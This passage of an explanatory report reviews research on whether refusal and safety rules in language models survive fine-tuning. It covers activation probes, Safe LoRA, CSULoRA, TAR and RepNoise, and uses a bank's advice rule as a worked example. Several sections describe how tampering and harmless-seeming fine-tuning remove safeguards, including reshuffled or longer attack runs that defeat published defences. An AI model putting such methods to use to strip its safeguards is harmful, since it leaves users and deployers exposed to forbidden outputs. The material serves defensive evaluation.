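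Just before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests shrank. Models whose compliance had risen by at least 10 points kept a median of 38% of it, while the others kept 87%. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless group, especially those the model went on to answer. On a scale where 0 is the original model's harmless average and 1 is its harmful average, the median was 0.39 for harmful requests that models answered and 0.62 for those they refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

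Some change at the later point is expected, because training on answers directly affects the activations that produce the first word. Cao and colleagues checked this with a probe for the length of the request, which is unrelated to harm. That probe also lost separation at the later point, keeping 58% of it in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. The harm probe's separation tracked the loss of refusals much more closely.

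### How a small update can break refusals

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a reason so little training is needed. They argue that a chat model represents harmful content in its internal activations, and that safety training mainly teaches it to turn this representation into a refusal, a step they call routing.

They used the Fisher information to measure how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. A high value means that a slight change in some direction greatly alters the probability of a refusal. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answering science questions. An update that happens to move the weights in the direction most sensitive for refusals can badly damage them while damaging other abilities much less.

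The researchers then took a model with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to further changes in the last layer's down-projection, one of the MLP matrices. In a separate comparison, science answers became only 1.2 times as sensitive. The fine-tuned model's later layers still produced a signal for refusal words, but the signal for compliant words had become stronger.

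Two interventions support the idea that further fine-tuning leaves the underlying distinction intact. After a 100-example update, training on just 10 safety examples reduced harmful answers to zero. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" also reduced the share of harmful answers without any training, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama version.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the safer model at the point where the answer begins. Doing this in the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal words. But the model computes the first word of its answer directly from the final layer's activations, so replacing them was almost bound to restore the preference and doesn't show that the problem started in that layer. In five of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested, the change was visible by the middle layers. The experiments support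 the view that fine-tuning disrupts a step somewhere between representing the request and starting the answer, but the exact location remains uncertain.

### What this means for a runtime probe

If the distinction survives fine-tuning, a probe may continue to work after the model's own refusals have weakened, depending on where it takes its reading. With thresholds set on the original models, probes at the end of the request missed at most 3% of harmful requests after fine-tuning. Probes just before the answer missed a median of 39% in the models with weakened refusals. A probe that averages over every token of the request, like the simple design Kramár and colleagues describe, kept 90 to 102% of the original separation.

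Within each model family, the later reading also ranked the fine-tuned versions fairly accurately by how much their refusals had weakened. A developer could use it to decide which versions to test first, without generating any answers. It doesn't give a violation rate, and its values aren't comparable between models. Some Gemma versions kept only 42 to 50% of the separation even though their compliance had risen by no more than 8 points, while Qwen3-32B kept 57 to 76% after rises of 11 to 20 points.

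The near-perfect scores come from an easy test. The harmful requests came from collections of dangerous prompts and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions, so the probes could partly rely on differences in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.96 against ordinary requests and 0.67 to 0.93 against harmless requests written to look harmful. With the original threshold, the probe at the end of the request flagged only 27 to 51% of the harmful requests from these sources. In the models with weakened refusals, it also lost about 16% of its separation on these sources.

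The experiment also didn't test attempts to fool the probe, and a user whose plain request is blocked may try a disguised one. The bank would also have to train a probe on its own pairs of forbidden and legitimate requests, which are far more alike than a bank robbery and a recipe. It is unknown whether that finer distinction would survive fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues caution that the model doesn't necessarily use a distinction that a probe can read. The bank only needs the probe to classify requests correctly. But someone trying to repair the model's own refusals would need to know what the model does with the information, and a probe can't show that.

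### Does freezing the original weights protect a rule?

Freezing the original weights doesn't guarantee that safety training survives. The frozen weights still produce Wx, but the adapter adds its own output to it, and even a rank-1 adapter can subtract 1.5 along one direction. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (Nair and Tao, 2026) wrongly infers from the frozen weights that low-rank methods "inherently preserve" safety training, and that companies in finance and healthcare must therefore use them to keep their safeguards.

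Nair and Tao also give an upper bound on the size of the adapter's change, (α/r)‖B‖‖A‖, where ‖B‖ and ‖A‖ measure the size of the two thin matrices. But training determines how large B and A become, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small change.

Their evidence for the safety claim comes from SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems. Qwen2.5-0.5B solved 2.33% of them before fine-tuning, 0.00% after full fine-tuning, 1.00% with an ordinary adapter and 1.33% with a variant called DoRA. Nair and Tao interpret the zero as a collapse of the model's safety and robustness training, but SVAMP doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The differences may also be only a few answers, since the scores fit a test of 300 problems with 7, 0, 3 and 4 solved. The same model solved 36% of the generally harder GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, so its low SVAMP score may reflect trouble with the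 answer format more than an inability to reason.

Direct tests contradict the claim. Cao and colleagues froze the original weights in all 120 of their adapter runs, yet 66 of the runs raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points. *SaLoRA* (2025) likewise reports that LoRA and two variants, DoRA and PiSSA, all weakened the safety of the models tested, even when the training data contained no harmful content.

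Adapters often cause less damage than full fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues compared the two on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples, using the released models and versions with additional safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered, averaged over two seeds.

| Version | Before | All weights, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 | Adapter, 100 | Adapter, 5,000 |
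|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with about 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| with 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| with about 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

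After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the released models with adapters were as safe as before. After 5,000, the released Llama answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The 100-example runs involved only about 20 weight updates, so the adapters may have learned little.

The comparison also makes full fine-tuning look worse than it needs to be. After 5,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned Llama's score on a four-option knowledge test had fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer would not deploy that model. The version with an adapter still scored 65.3%, so it could easily pass a general quality check despite its weakened refusals.

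### Refusals that researchers added themselves

Most of this evidence concerns the broad refusal training that developers gave their models before release. The bank's rule is narrower, and its adapter was trained on far fewer examples. That could make the rule more fragile, but it could also be more durable if ordinary training data rarely affect the directions it uses.

The versions with additional safety training in the last table are closer to the bank's case, although Guo and colleagues apparently updated all the weights to add it. Before further fine-tuning, these versions gave no harmful answers on the test. But after adapter training on 5,000 Alpaca examples, the Llama version with 256 safety examples answered 58.8% of harmful requests, compared with 44.8% for the released model. Both Qwen versions with extra safety training also ended up worse than the released one. A perfect score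 immediately after a rule is trained in is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule will last.

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) installed refusals by training a rank-8 adapter on safe answers and merging it into Llama-2-7B. They then trained a second adapter on another task. They found that this second round of training did not effectively break the safety training when its data contained nothing harmful. When they used their own protective method, the share of harmful answers was 43.8% before training on film-review sentiment and 42.4% afterwards.

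That is less encouraging than it sounds, because the model still gave harmful answers to over 40% of the test requests and so had little of a rule to lose. The learning rate in the second stage was also a hundredth of that in the first, and a twentieth of the rate that Cao and colleagues used for their adapters. After the same sentiment training, a model with no safety training gave fewer harmful answers (34.2%) than the ordinary safety-trained version did (48.6%). This may be because a model trained to label reviews also gives short, useless answers to other requests.

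Huang and colleagues also compared merging the first adapter with continuing to train it, but only with data that included 10% harmful examples, so the comparison doesn't test ordinary fine-tuning. With standard safety training, merging led to fewer harmful answers after the sentiment task (55.7% against 58.2%) and a news-classification task (53.4% against 59.0%), but more after mathematics (77.6% against 70.6%).

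### A trained habit that mostly lasted

The most encouraging result comes from Plaut (2026), *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, which tested agents on 144 simulated tasks in which a careless action could cause harm. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes medicine without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record, but after safety training it asked the user to confirm the amount.

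Plaut trained four models with low-rank adapters and direct preference optimisation, first to prefer safe behaviour and then to prefer helpful behaviour. Half of the tasks were for training and the other half for testing. A language model scored safety and helpfulness separately from 0 to 3, and it was always a different model from the one that had scored the training data. Plaut then calculated how much of the safety gain remained:

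persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_safe is the safety score after safety training alone, S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_both is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means the later training did no damage, and 0 means it erased the gain from safety training. The setting β controls how far each stage can move from its starting model, with lower values allowing more movement.

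| Share of safety gain remaining | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 105% |
| Average | 84% | 84% |

The value above 100% is probably noise. Rank-64 adapters gave roughly the same results. When safety training came second, it removed almost all of the earlier gain in helpfulness, leaving an average of 11% or 4%.

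Preference optimisation penalises movement away from the starting model, which in the second stage was the safety-trained one. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it might erase more of the safety training. Plaut replies that the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed the models a great deal. He suggests that safe and helpful behaviour may overlap in these tasks, because an agent that gathers information before acting can score well on both. He also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

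The bank's rule may have less of this overlap. A customer who wants to be told which fund to buy will find a refusal unhelpful, however politely the assistant explains it. Plaut also trained a general habit of caution rather than a fixed rule with a precise boundary, and tested it on one benchmark.

None of these experiments installs a single narrow rule with an adapter, fine-tunes the model on ordinary supervised data, and tests it on both forbidden requests and similar legitimate ones. The bank would have to run that experiment on its own assistant. It could adapt Plaut's formula by using violation rates and including a control model that gets the new customer-service training without the rule. Suppose the control breaks the rule on 90% of forbidden requests, and the assistant breaks it on 5% before the new training and 22% afterwards. Then (90 − 22)/(90 − 5), or 80%, of the rule's effect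 remains, but customers who ask for forbidden advice get it more than four times as often.

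## Keeping the rule through fine-tuning that the provider controls

Whoever runs the later training chooses the data and the settings and decides whether to release the result. If the bank fine-tunes its own assistant, it can add examples of the advice rule to the new data, limit what the training changes, correct the finished weights, or throw them away.

### Mixing in examples of the rule

The simplest protection is to include some of the rule's examples in the new data, so that training rewards correct refusals as well as good explanations.

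An early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), suggests roughly how many safety examples to include. The researchers took base models with no safety training and trained rank-4 adapters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 dangerous requests with safe answers. Harmful answers became less common with as few as 100 safety examples and much less common with 500 to 1,000, or about 2 to 5% of the data. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly changed. With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

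Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The bank already has such requests, because it wrote a legitimate twin for each forbidden request. For 3,000 customer conversations, it might start by adding about 90 forbidden requests (3%) and their 90 twins. That number is only a guess, because the study trained broad safety into models that had none and did not test whether an existing rule survives fine-tuning.

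The wording of the requests also matters. Models trained on dangerous questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", obeyed dangerous instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", more often than models trained on instructions did. The bank should therefore include both questions, such as "Which fund should I buy?", and instructions, such as "Write an investment plan for my $80,000".

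### How Safe LoRA corrects a finished adapter

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct the adapter after training, without any extra data. They need the model's weights from before and after its safety training, which are available for many open models as a "base" and a "chat" version. For each matrix that the adapter changes by ΔW, the method has four steps:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
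2. Build the projection Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps the part that lies in the directions of V and removes the rest.
3. Measure how much the projection changes the update: s = ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖ĈΔW‖). The top multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the projection changes nothing, s is 1.
4. If s is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave it alone.

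Take a tiny matrix with one input and two outputs. Its weights are (1, 1) before safety training and (4, 5) afterwards, so V = (3, 4) and VᵀV = 25. The projection is

Ĉ = (1/25) [9 12; 12 16] = [0.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

Suppose later fine-tuning adds (2, −1) to the weights. The projection of this update is (0.24, 0.32), and the similarity s between the two is 0.16/(2.24 × 0.40), or about 0.18. This is below the threshold τ of 0.35, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection, and the weights end at (4.24, 5.32) instead of (6, 4). Safe LoRA would leave an update of (1, 2) unchanged, because its similarity is 0.98.

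The update (−1.5, −2) undoes half of the safety training, but it lies exactly along V, so its similarity is 1 and Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. The method therefore offers no protection against an update that moves straight back along the directions of V. It relies on the hypothesis, stated by Hsu and colleagues, that fine-tuning damages safety by moving away from those directions.

For speed, the researchers normally replace Ĉ with C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, which took 0.009 seconds to compute instead of 2.2. C is not a true projection because it also rescales the update. In the example, it gives (1.2, 1.6), which has the right direction but five times the correct length. C has an advantage when V is square and invertible, because the exact formula then gives the identity matrix and removes nothing, whereas C still gives more weight to the directions that safety training changed most.

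Safe LoRA worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5, and fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions raised the average from 1.06 to 2.25. Safe LoRA brought it back to 1.09 and improved general answer quality from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10, though the original model had scored 6.31. On Llama-3-8B, training on ordinary dialogue summaries left little to repair. Safe LoRA reduced harmfulness only from 1.16 to 1.15 and lowered the summary score from 49.0% to 47.6%.

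Hsu and colleagues also mixed safety examples into Alpaca, which left harmfulness at 2.04. But they apparently added only about 10 examples to roughly 50,000, so the result is weak evidence about a 3% mixture.

The bank could build V for its own rule from the weights with and without the rule adapter, but projecting the new update onto V might then preserve the very change that weakens the rule. In the earlier toy case, one direction controls refusal and the new training subtracts 1.5 along it. Safe LoRA's projection would keep the −1.5 and remove everything else the model had learned. For a narrow rule, it makes more sense to remove the part of the update along V and keep the rest, (I − Ĉ)ΔW.

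### Gentler corrections

Two other methods act during training. SaLoRA gives the adapter a fixed safety module and special starting values, meant to preserve the model's activations on safety prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe AsFT as keeping each training step in line with the safety direction.

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, return to correcting the finished adapter, but shrink the suspect parts instead of deleting them. They find the main input and output directions of V and split the update into four blocks. One block lies within both sets of directions, two lie within one set only, and the last lies outside both. The first block stays unchanged. Each of the others is multiplied by

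1/(1 + λ), where λ = E_block / (E_aligned + 0.05 E_total)

E is the sum of a block's squared entries, and "aligned" refers to the unchanged block. If the total is 10, with 1 in the aligned block and 3 in each of the others, λ is 3/1.5 = 2 and the other blocks shrink to a third of their size. If the aligned block has 7 and the others have 1 each, the other blocks keep 88% of their size. An update therefore shrinks heavily only when most of it lies outside the safety directions.

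The researchers trained two models on 20,000 examples, of which 19,000 taught the models to follow detailed instructions and 1,000 were unsafe. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse a harmful request and how well it followed detailed instructions.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: not refused | Llama: instructions followed | Gemma 3 4B: not refused | Gemma: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
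| Original model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| SaLoRA | 40.6% | 81.6% | 54.6% | 85.0% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models while keeping 60% of the new skill on Llama and all of it on Gemma. Safe LoRA, at its default threshold, worked on Gemma but not at all on Llama. The experiment used a single random seed and identified refusals by matching a list of phrases. It also didn't measure over-refusal, so the near-zero rates may come with refusals of some legitimate requests.

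Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, leave the new update alone and add safety back on top:

W_restored = W_tuned + αPδ

δ is the difference between the safe model and a deliberately damaged copy, and α sets the strength. P projects onto the directions that matter most in the safe model's layers when it refuses harmful requests. The researchers found these directions by running 128 such requests through the model. After adapter training on news classification, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of harmful requests in one benchmark. LSSF raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. RESTA, an earlier method that adds back all of δ, raised refusals to 51% and cut accuracy to 69%. Here too, the training data apparently contained harmful examples, and the main experiments did not measure over-refusal.

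The same idea is easy to try with a saved rule adapter. In the toy case, the new training left a total of 0.5. Adding the rule adapter again at half strength raises this to 1.5, above the refusal threshold of 1, but may also push some legitimate twins over the threshold.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Safe LoRA and its successors are based on the assumption that safety occupies its own subspace, or set of directions, in the weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

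Researchers first fine-tuned the models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each weight update that lay in the main directions of safety training. This made the mathematics training more effective and the harmful training more harmful than keeping the part that lay in random directions. Safety training had evidently changed directions that strongly affect behaviour of any kind.

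Next, the researchers mixed 20% harmful data into the mathematics data and looked for a projection that would remove the harm but keep the improvement in mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-3B on this mixture raised its mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. With half of the directions left, chosen by their importance in safety training, accuracy was 65% and harmfulness 1.69. With directions taken from a random matrix, accuracy was 64% and harmfulness 1.57. The projection based on safety training therefore removed about three-fifths of the added harmfulness but also two-thirds of the accuracy gain, and random directions did about as well.

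This suggests another explanation for Safe LoRA's successes. By shrinking the update in some layers, it may undo part of the fine-tuning, including whatever part caused the damage. Training for fewer steps could have a similar effect, so a developer would need to compare the two before crediting the projection.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts produce activations in largely overlapping subspaces, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. That conclusion goes further than their measurements. Cao and colleagues' probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Both findings can be true because the overlap score compares the main directions in which activations vary. Two groups can share nearly all of these and still have different averages along one direction, and a probe can use that difference to separate them.

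The *CSULoRA* paper accepts much of the objection. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, call their subspace a proxy that may be entangled with other learning, and offer their method as a practical correction without guarantees. Zhou and colleagues instead claim that the safety subspace is isolated from general abilities. They don't address the objection, but they use a different method to find their subspace, based on activations during refusals, so the tests by Ponkshe and colleagues don't settle whether it is distinct. The question is open for the bank's rule, because distinguishing between two kinds of question about the same fund could be more entangled with ordinary knowledge than refusing to discuss weapons.

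### When the result depends on the test

Each of these methods looks good in its own paper, but the papers use different models, settings, questions and judges. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared ordinary adapters with Safe LoRA under the same conditions. They used four models, five data sets and four adapter settings (rank 16 or 64, on two attention matrices or all linear matrices), and saved a copy of the adapter after each of five epochs. The table shows accuracy on the new task, followed by the share of unsafe questions that received harmful answers.

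| Model and task | Original | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA, most accurate copy | Safe LoRA, safest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 45.9% / 5.1% | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, science | 48.1% / 5.1% | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 57.7% / 27.0% | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| Qwen 8B, science | 23.7% / 6.8% | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

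On mathematics, Safe LoRA made Llama safer with almost no loss of accuracy, and made Qwen 4B both safer and more accurate. On science, it left Qwen 8B less accurate and less safe than the ordinary adapter did. Choosing the safest copy can also sacrifice a lot of accuracy for a small gain in safety. For Llama on mathematics, it lowered accuracy by 18 points and avoided about a dozen harmful answers out of 1,840. The researchers picked that copy from as many as 20 by its score on the same questions, so it would probably score slightly worse on new ones.

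The measured change in safety could depend on the benchmark too. After mathematics training, the same judge rated Llama 8B clearly safer than the original model on one set of unsafe questions and less safe on another. The choice of judge also mattered. As Llama 1B trained on Alpaca, one judge rated fewer of its answers harmful, while another rated more of them compliant.

Some apparent damage was incoherence that the judge mistook for harm. On Qwen 4B, harmfulness rates rose as the answers became less coherent. After training on multiple-choice questions, the model's harmfulness rate was 48.7% with an ordinary adapter and as low as 4.5% with Safe LoRA, but part of that drop may come from the judge no longer mistaking incoherent answers for harmful ones. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference model, alongside safety scores.

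### Repairing a model after the damage

If a rule has failed, the bank can train it in again. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples were enough after a small, harmless update, but heavier damage is harder to repair.

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested repairs on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B after deliberately weakening their safeguards, which is a harsher test than ordinary fine-tuning. They retrained the models with six methods, using 950 safety examples from one collection or 500 from another, then asked them 1,900 dangerous questions. Direct preference optimisation generally restored the most safety, though not in models that ordinary low-rank adapters had damaged. It also tended to lower Llama's scores on general tests.

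The smaller data set gave weaker repairs and sometimes did serious harm. In one case, repairing Llama with a low-rank adapter cut its average score on general tests from 77.5 to 55.8, a drop that a bank testing only refusals would have missed. The researchers attribute the drop to a loss of instruction following, which includes giving answers in the required format.

Unnecessary repairs can also do harm. Most attempts to weaken Gemma had failed, and when Zhang and colleagues repaired the resulting models anyway, three of the six repair methods made them less safe. The bank shouldn't retrain a rule that still passes its test.

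Over five rounds of damage and repair, Llama's general ability declined modestly and each repair tended to restore less. With the smaller data set, the first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers from 74% to 63%, but in later rounds the share settled at about 77%. The model did not return to its starting point even when damage and repair used the same examples with the preferred answers swapped. A bank that still has its earlier weights should go back to them instead of repairing the model repeatedly.

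### Retest, then restore or reject

For the bank's planned training on customer conversations, this evidence suggests the following procedure:

1. Save the current model, the rule adapter and the rule's training examples. Record the current violation and over-refusal rates, and decide in advance how much worse each may get.
2. Add forbidden requests and their legitimate twins to the new data, keeping both separate from the test. Train at least three versions that differ only in their random seed, since the seed alone can change the result.
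3. Measure the perplexity of each version's answers and read a sample. If the answers are incoherent, discard the version without interpreting its safety score.
4. Run the paired tests on each version in the form that customers will use, merged or separate, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
5. If every version passes, choose the one that explains products best and confirm its result on fresh cases.

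Training with several seeds tests both whether a version can be released and whether the recipe is reliable. Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 6% and three versions, each trained with a different seed, score 4%, 5% and 14%. The bank could release one of the first two if it also passes the fresh test. But the third shows that the same data and settings can produce a version that exceeds the limit, so the bank should fix the recipe before it trains again next quarter.

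If every version fails, the bank should return to the saved model and change, for example, the share of rule examples or the number of training steps. It can also try CSULoRA or add back part of the rule adapter, both of which take little computing. Training the rule last is another option, but it can undo much of the new skill, as it did in Plaut's experiments. Each attempt produces a new model that has to pass the whole test, including the twins and the product explanations. If none passes, the bank can keep the old assistant and put the best explanations in its prompt.

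## Testing durability when someone else holds the weights

If the bank licenses its assistant to an independent brokerage, the brokerage runs the model on its own servers and can fine-tune it as it likes. The bank can no longer test the result, restore an older version or refuse to release it.

### What stays with the model

While the bank runs the assistant itself, a runtime check is easier to change and audit than a trained-in rule, and far more reliable where code can express the rule. Once someone else holds the weights, the trained-in rule has the advantage. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can release filters along with a model, but anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Only a rule merged into the weights is sure to travel with the model, which is why the analyst on a closed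 network needed a model that could refuse by itself.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. When an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot roll back users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues were writing.

The brokerage might weaken the advice rule by accident, since ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals. Someone else might want to remove the rule, but may not need the bank's file to get a model without it. If the bank built its assistant on an open model, anyone can download the original, which never had the rule. A durable rule then protects only what the bank added, such as detailed knowledge of its products. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so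 a defence can only increase the amount of fine-tuning and data needed to remove them.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training improves a model's behaviour at its current weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to improve the behaviour it will have after someone else has trained it. Their method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), works as follows:

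1. The developer gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy to remove the safeguard, which moves its weights from θ to θ + δ.
3. The developer calculates which change to the copy's weights would make it safer.
4. The developer applies that change to the original weights θ, together with a correction that protects ordinary abilities. The process then repeats with a new simulated attack.

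Training therefore minimises

λ₁ · average of L_safe(θ + δ) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

L_safe is low when the attacked copy behaves safely, and it is averaged over the simulated attacks. L_keep is low when the released model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations stay close to what they were. The two λs set the balance between these losses. The displacement δ depends on θ, but calculating that dependence exactly would take a lot of compute, so TAR treats δ as fixed when it calculates the change to θ.

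In the earlier toy case, later training cut the rule's contribution from 2 to 0.5, below the refusal threshold of 1. If TAR simulated an attack that also subtracted 1.5, it might raise the contribution to 2.6, which would leave 1.1 after the attack, still above the threshold. An attack that subtracts 3 would still succeed.

Most of the experiments tested knowledge related to weapons, using multiple-choice questions on harmless proxy topics. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, Llama-3-8B with TAR answered an average of 35.2% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Models with other defences answered 61 to 66% correctly, and the undefended model 70.5%. However, TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

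The benefit was much smaller for refusals, which are closer to the bank's rule. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the model trained with TAR and 72.5% against the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Repeating the original tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) re-examined TAR and RepNoise and showed that such results can be fragile. RepNoise is a defence that trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into random noise. Its developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

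The original RepNoise test used the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran each test five times. In two of the three settings, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended model. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had originally failed or only partly succeeded. They ran each attack five times, and the most successful run of each raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

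An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so an average understates the risk. If each run has an independent 20% chance of removing the safeguard, five runs have a 67% chance of at least one success. Even if a defender sees no failures in five runs, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per run.

The training software mattered too. When the researchers replaced the original code with a widely used standard trainer, the model defended with RepNoise was no better protected than the undefended model.

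The format of the prompt changed the results even without further training. The first TAR model released scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, which is roughly chance. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format and graded its full answers, it scored over 45%, so it still had knowledge that the original test had missed. TAR's developers then corrected a problem in their training data and released a second version without this weakness, but that version often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

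The wider tests revealed more side effects:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Undefended | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

A developer who measured only general knowledge would see a loss of about 10 points and miss the near-total loss of mathematical ability. The last row is just as important for anyone with several rules to protect, because it shows that TAR strengthened one safeguard, against weapons knowledge, while the model's ordinary refusals became weaker.

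### Twenty-one models under the same test

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common test that avoids several of these problems. They tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, two of which were harmless fine-tuning, and tried 40 variants of nearly every pairing of model and tampering. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help.

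The researchers counted a tampered model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with ten choices per question. Without this requirement, they could have mistaken a badly damaged model for a dangerous one. Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% in the run that maximised harmfulness without regard to capability.

Even with the cap, the worst-case harmfulness of every model exceeded 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights, it was 0.86 to 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, scored up to 0.88 and 0.93 in preliminary tests. Some of the smallest models scored lower because they gave less useful answers, though they refused about as rarely as the larger ones.

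Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with additional defences. TAR had the clearest effect, reducing worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76 and raising refusals after malicious tampering from 10% to 38%. But it also made the model less capable, for legitimate users as well as attackers. Before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but more lenient grading raised the score only to 0.24.

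CRL, a defence that groups the model's representations of harmful requests together, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious tampering, average harmfulness was 0.85 with or without CRL.

### When the attacker trains for longer

A defender chooses the simulated attack before releasing the weights, but a real attacker doesn't have to stay within its limits. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each was built around a limited attacker, such as one who makes only a small change or trains for only a few steps.

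They tested six of the defences on four models by continuing one attack and measuring harmfulness at 21 points along the way. All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released, by an average of 0.37 on the 0-to-1 scale. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

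One response is to simulate longer attacks, but TAR needs a new simulated attack for every update, which soon becomes too expensive. The method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), called PATCHER, runs a long simulated attack once and reuses its displacement δ for several updates. Each update reduces

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

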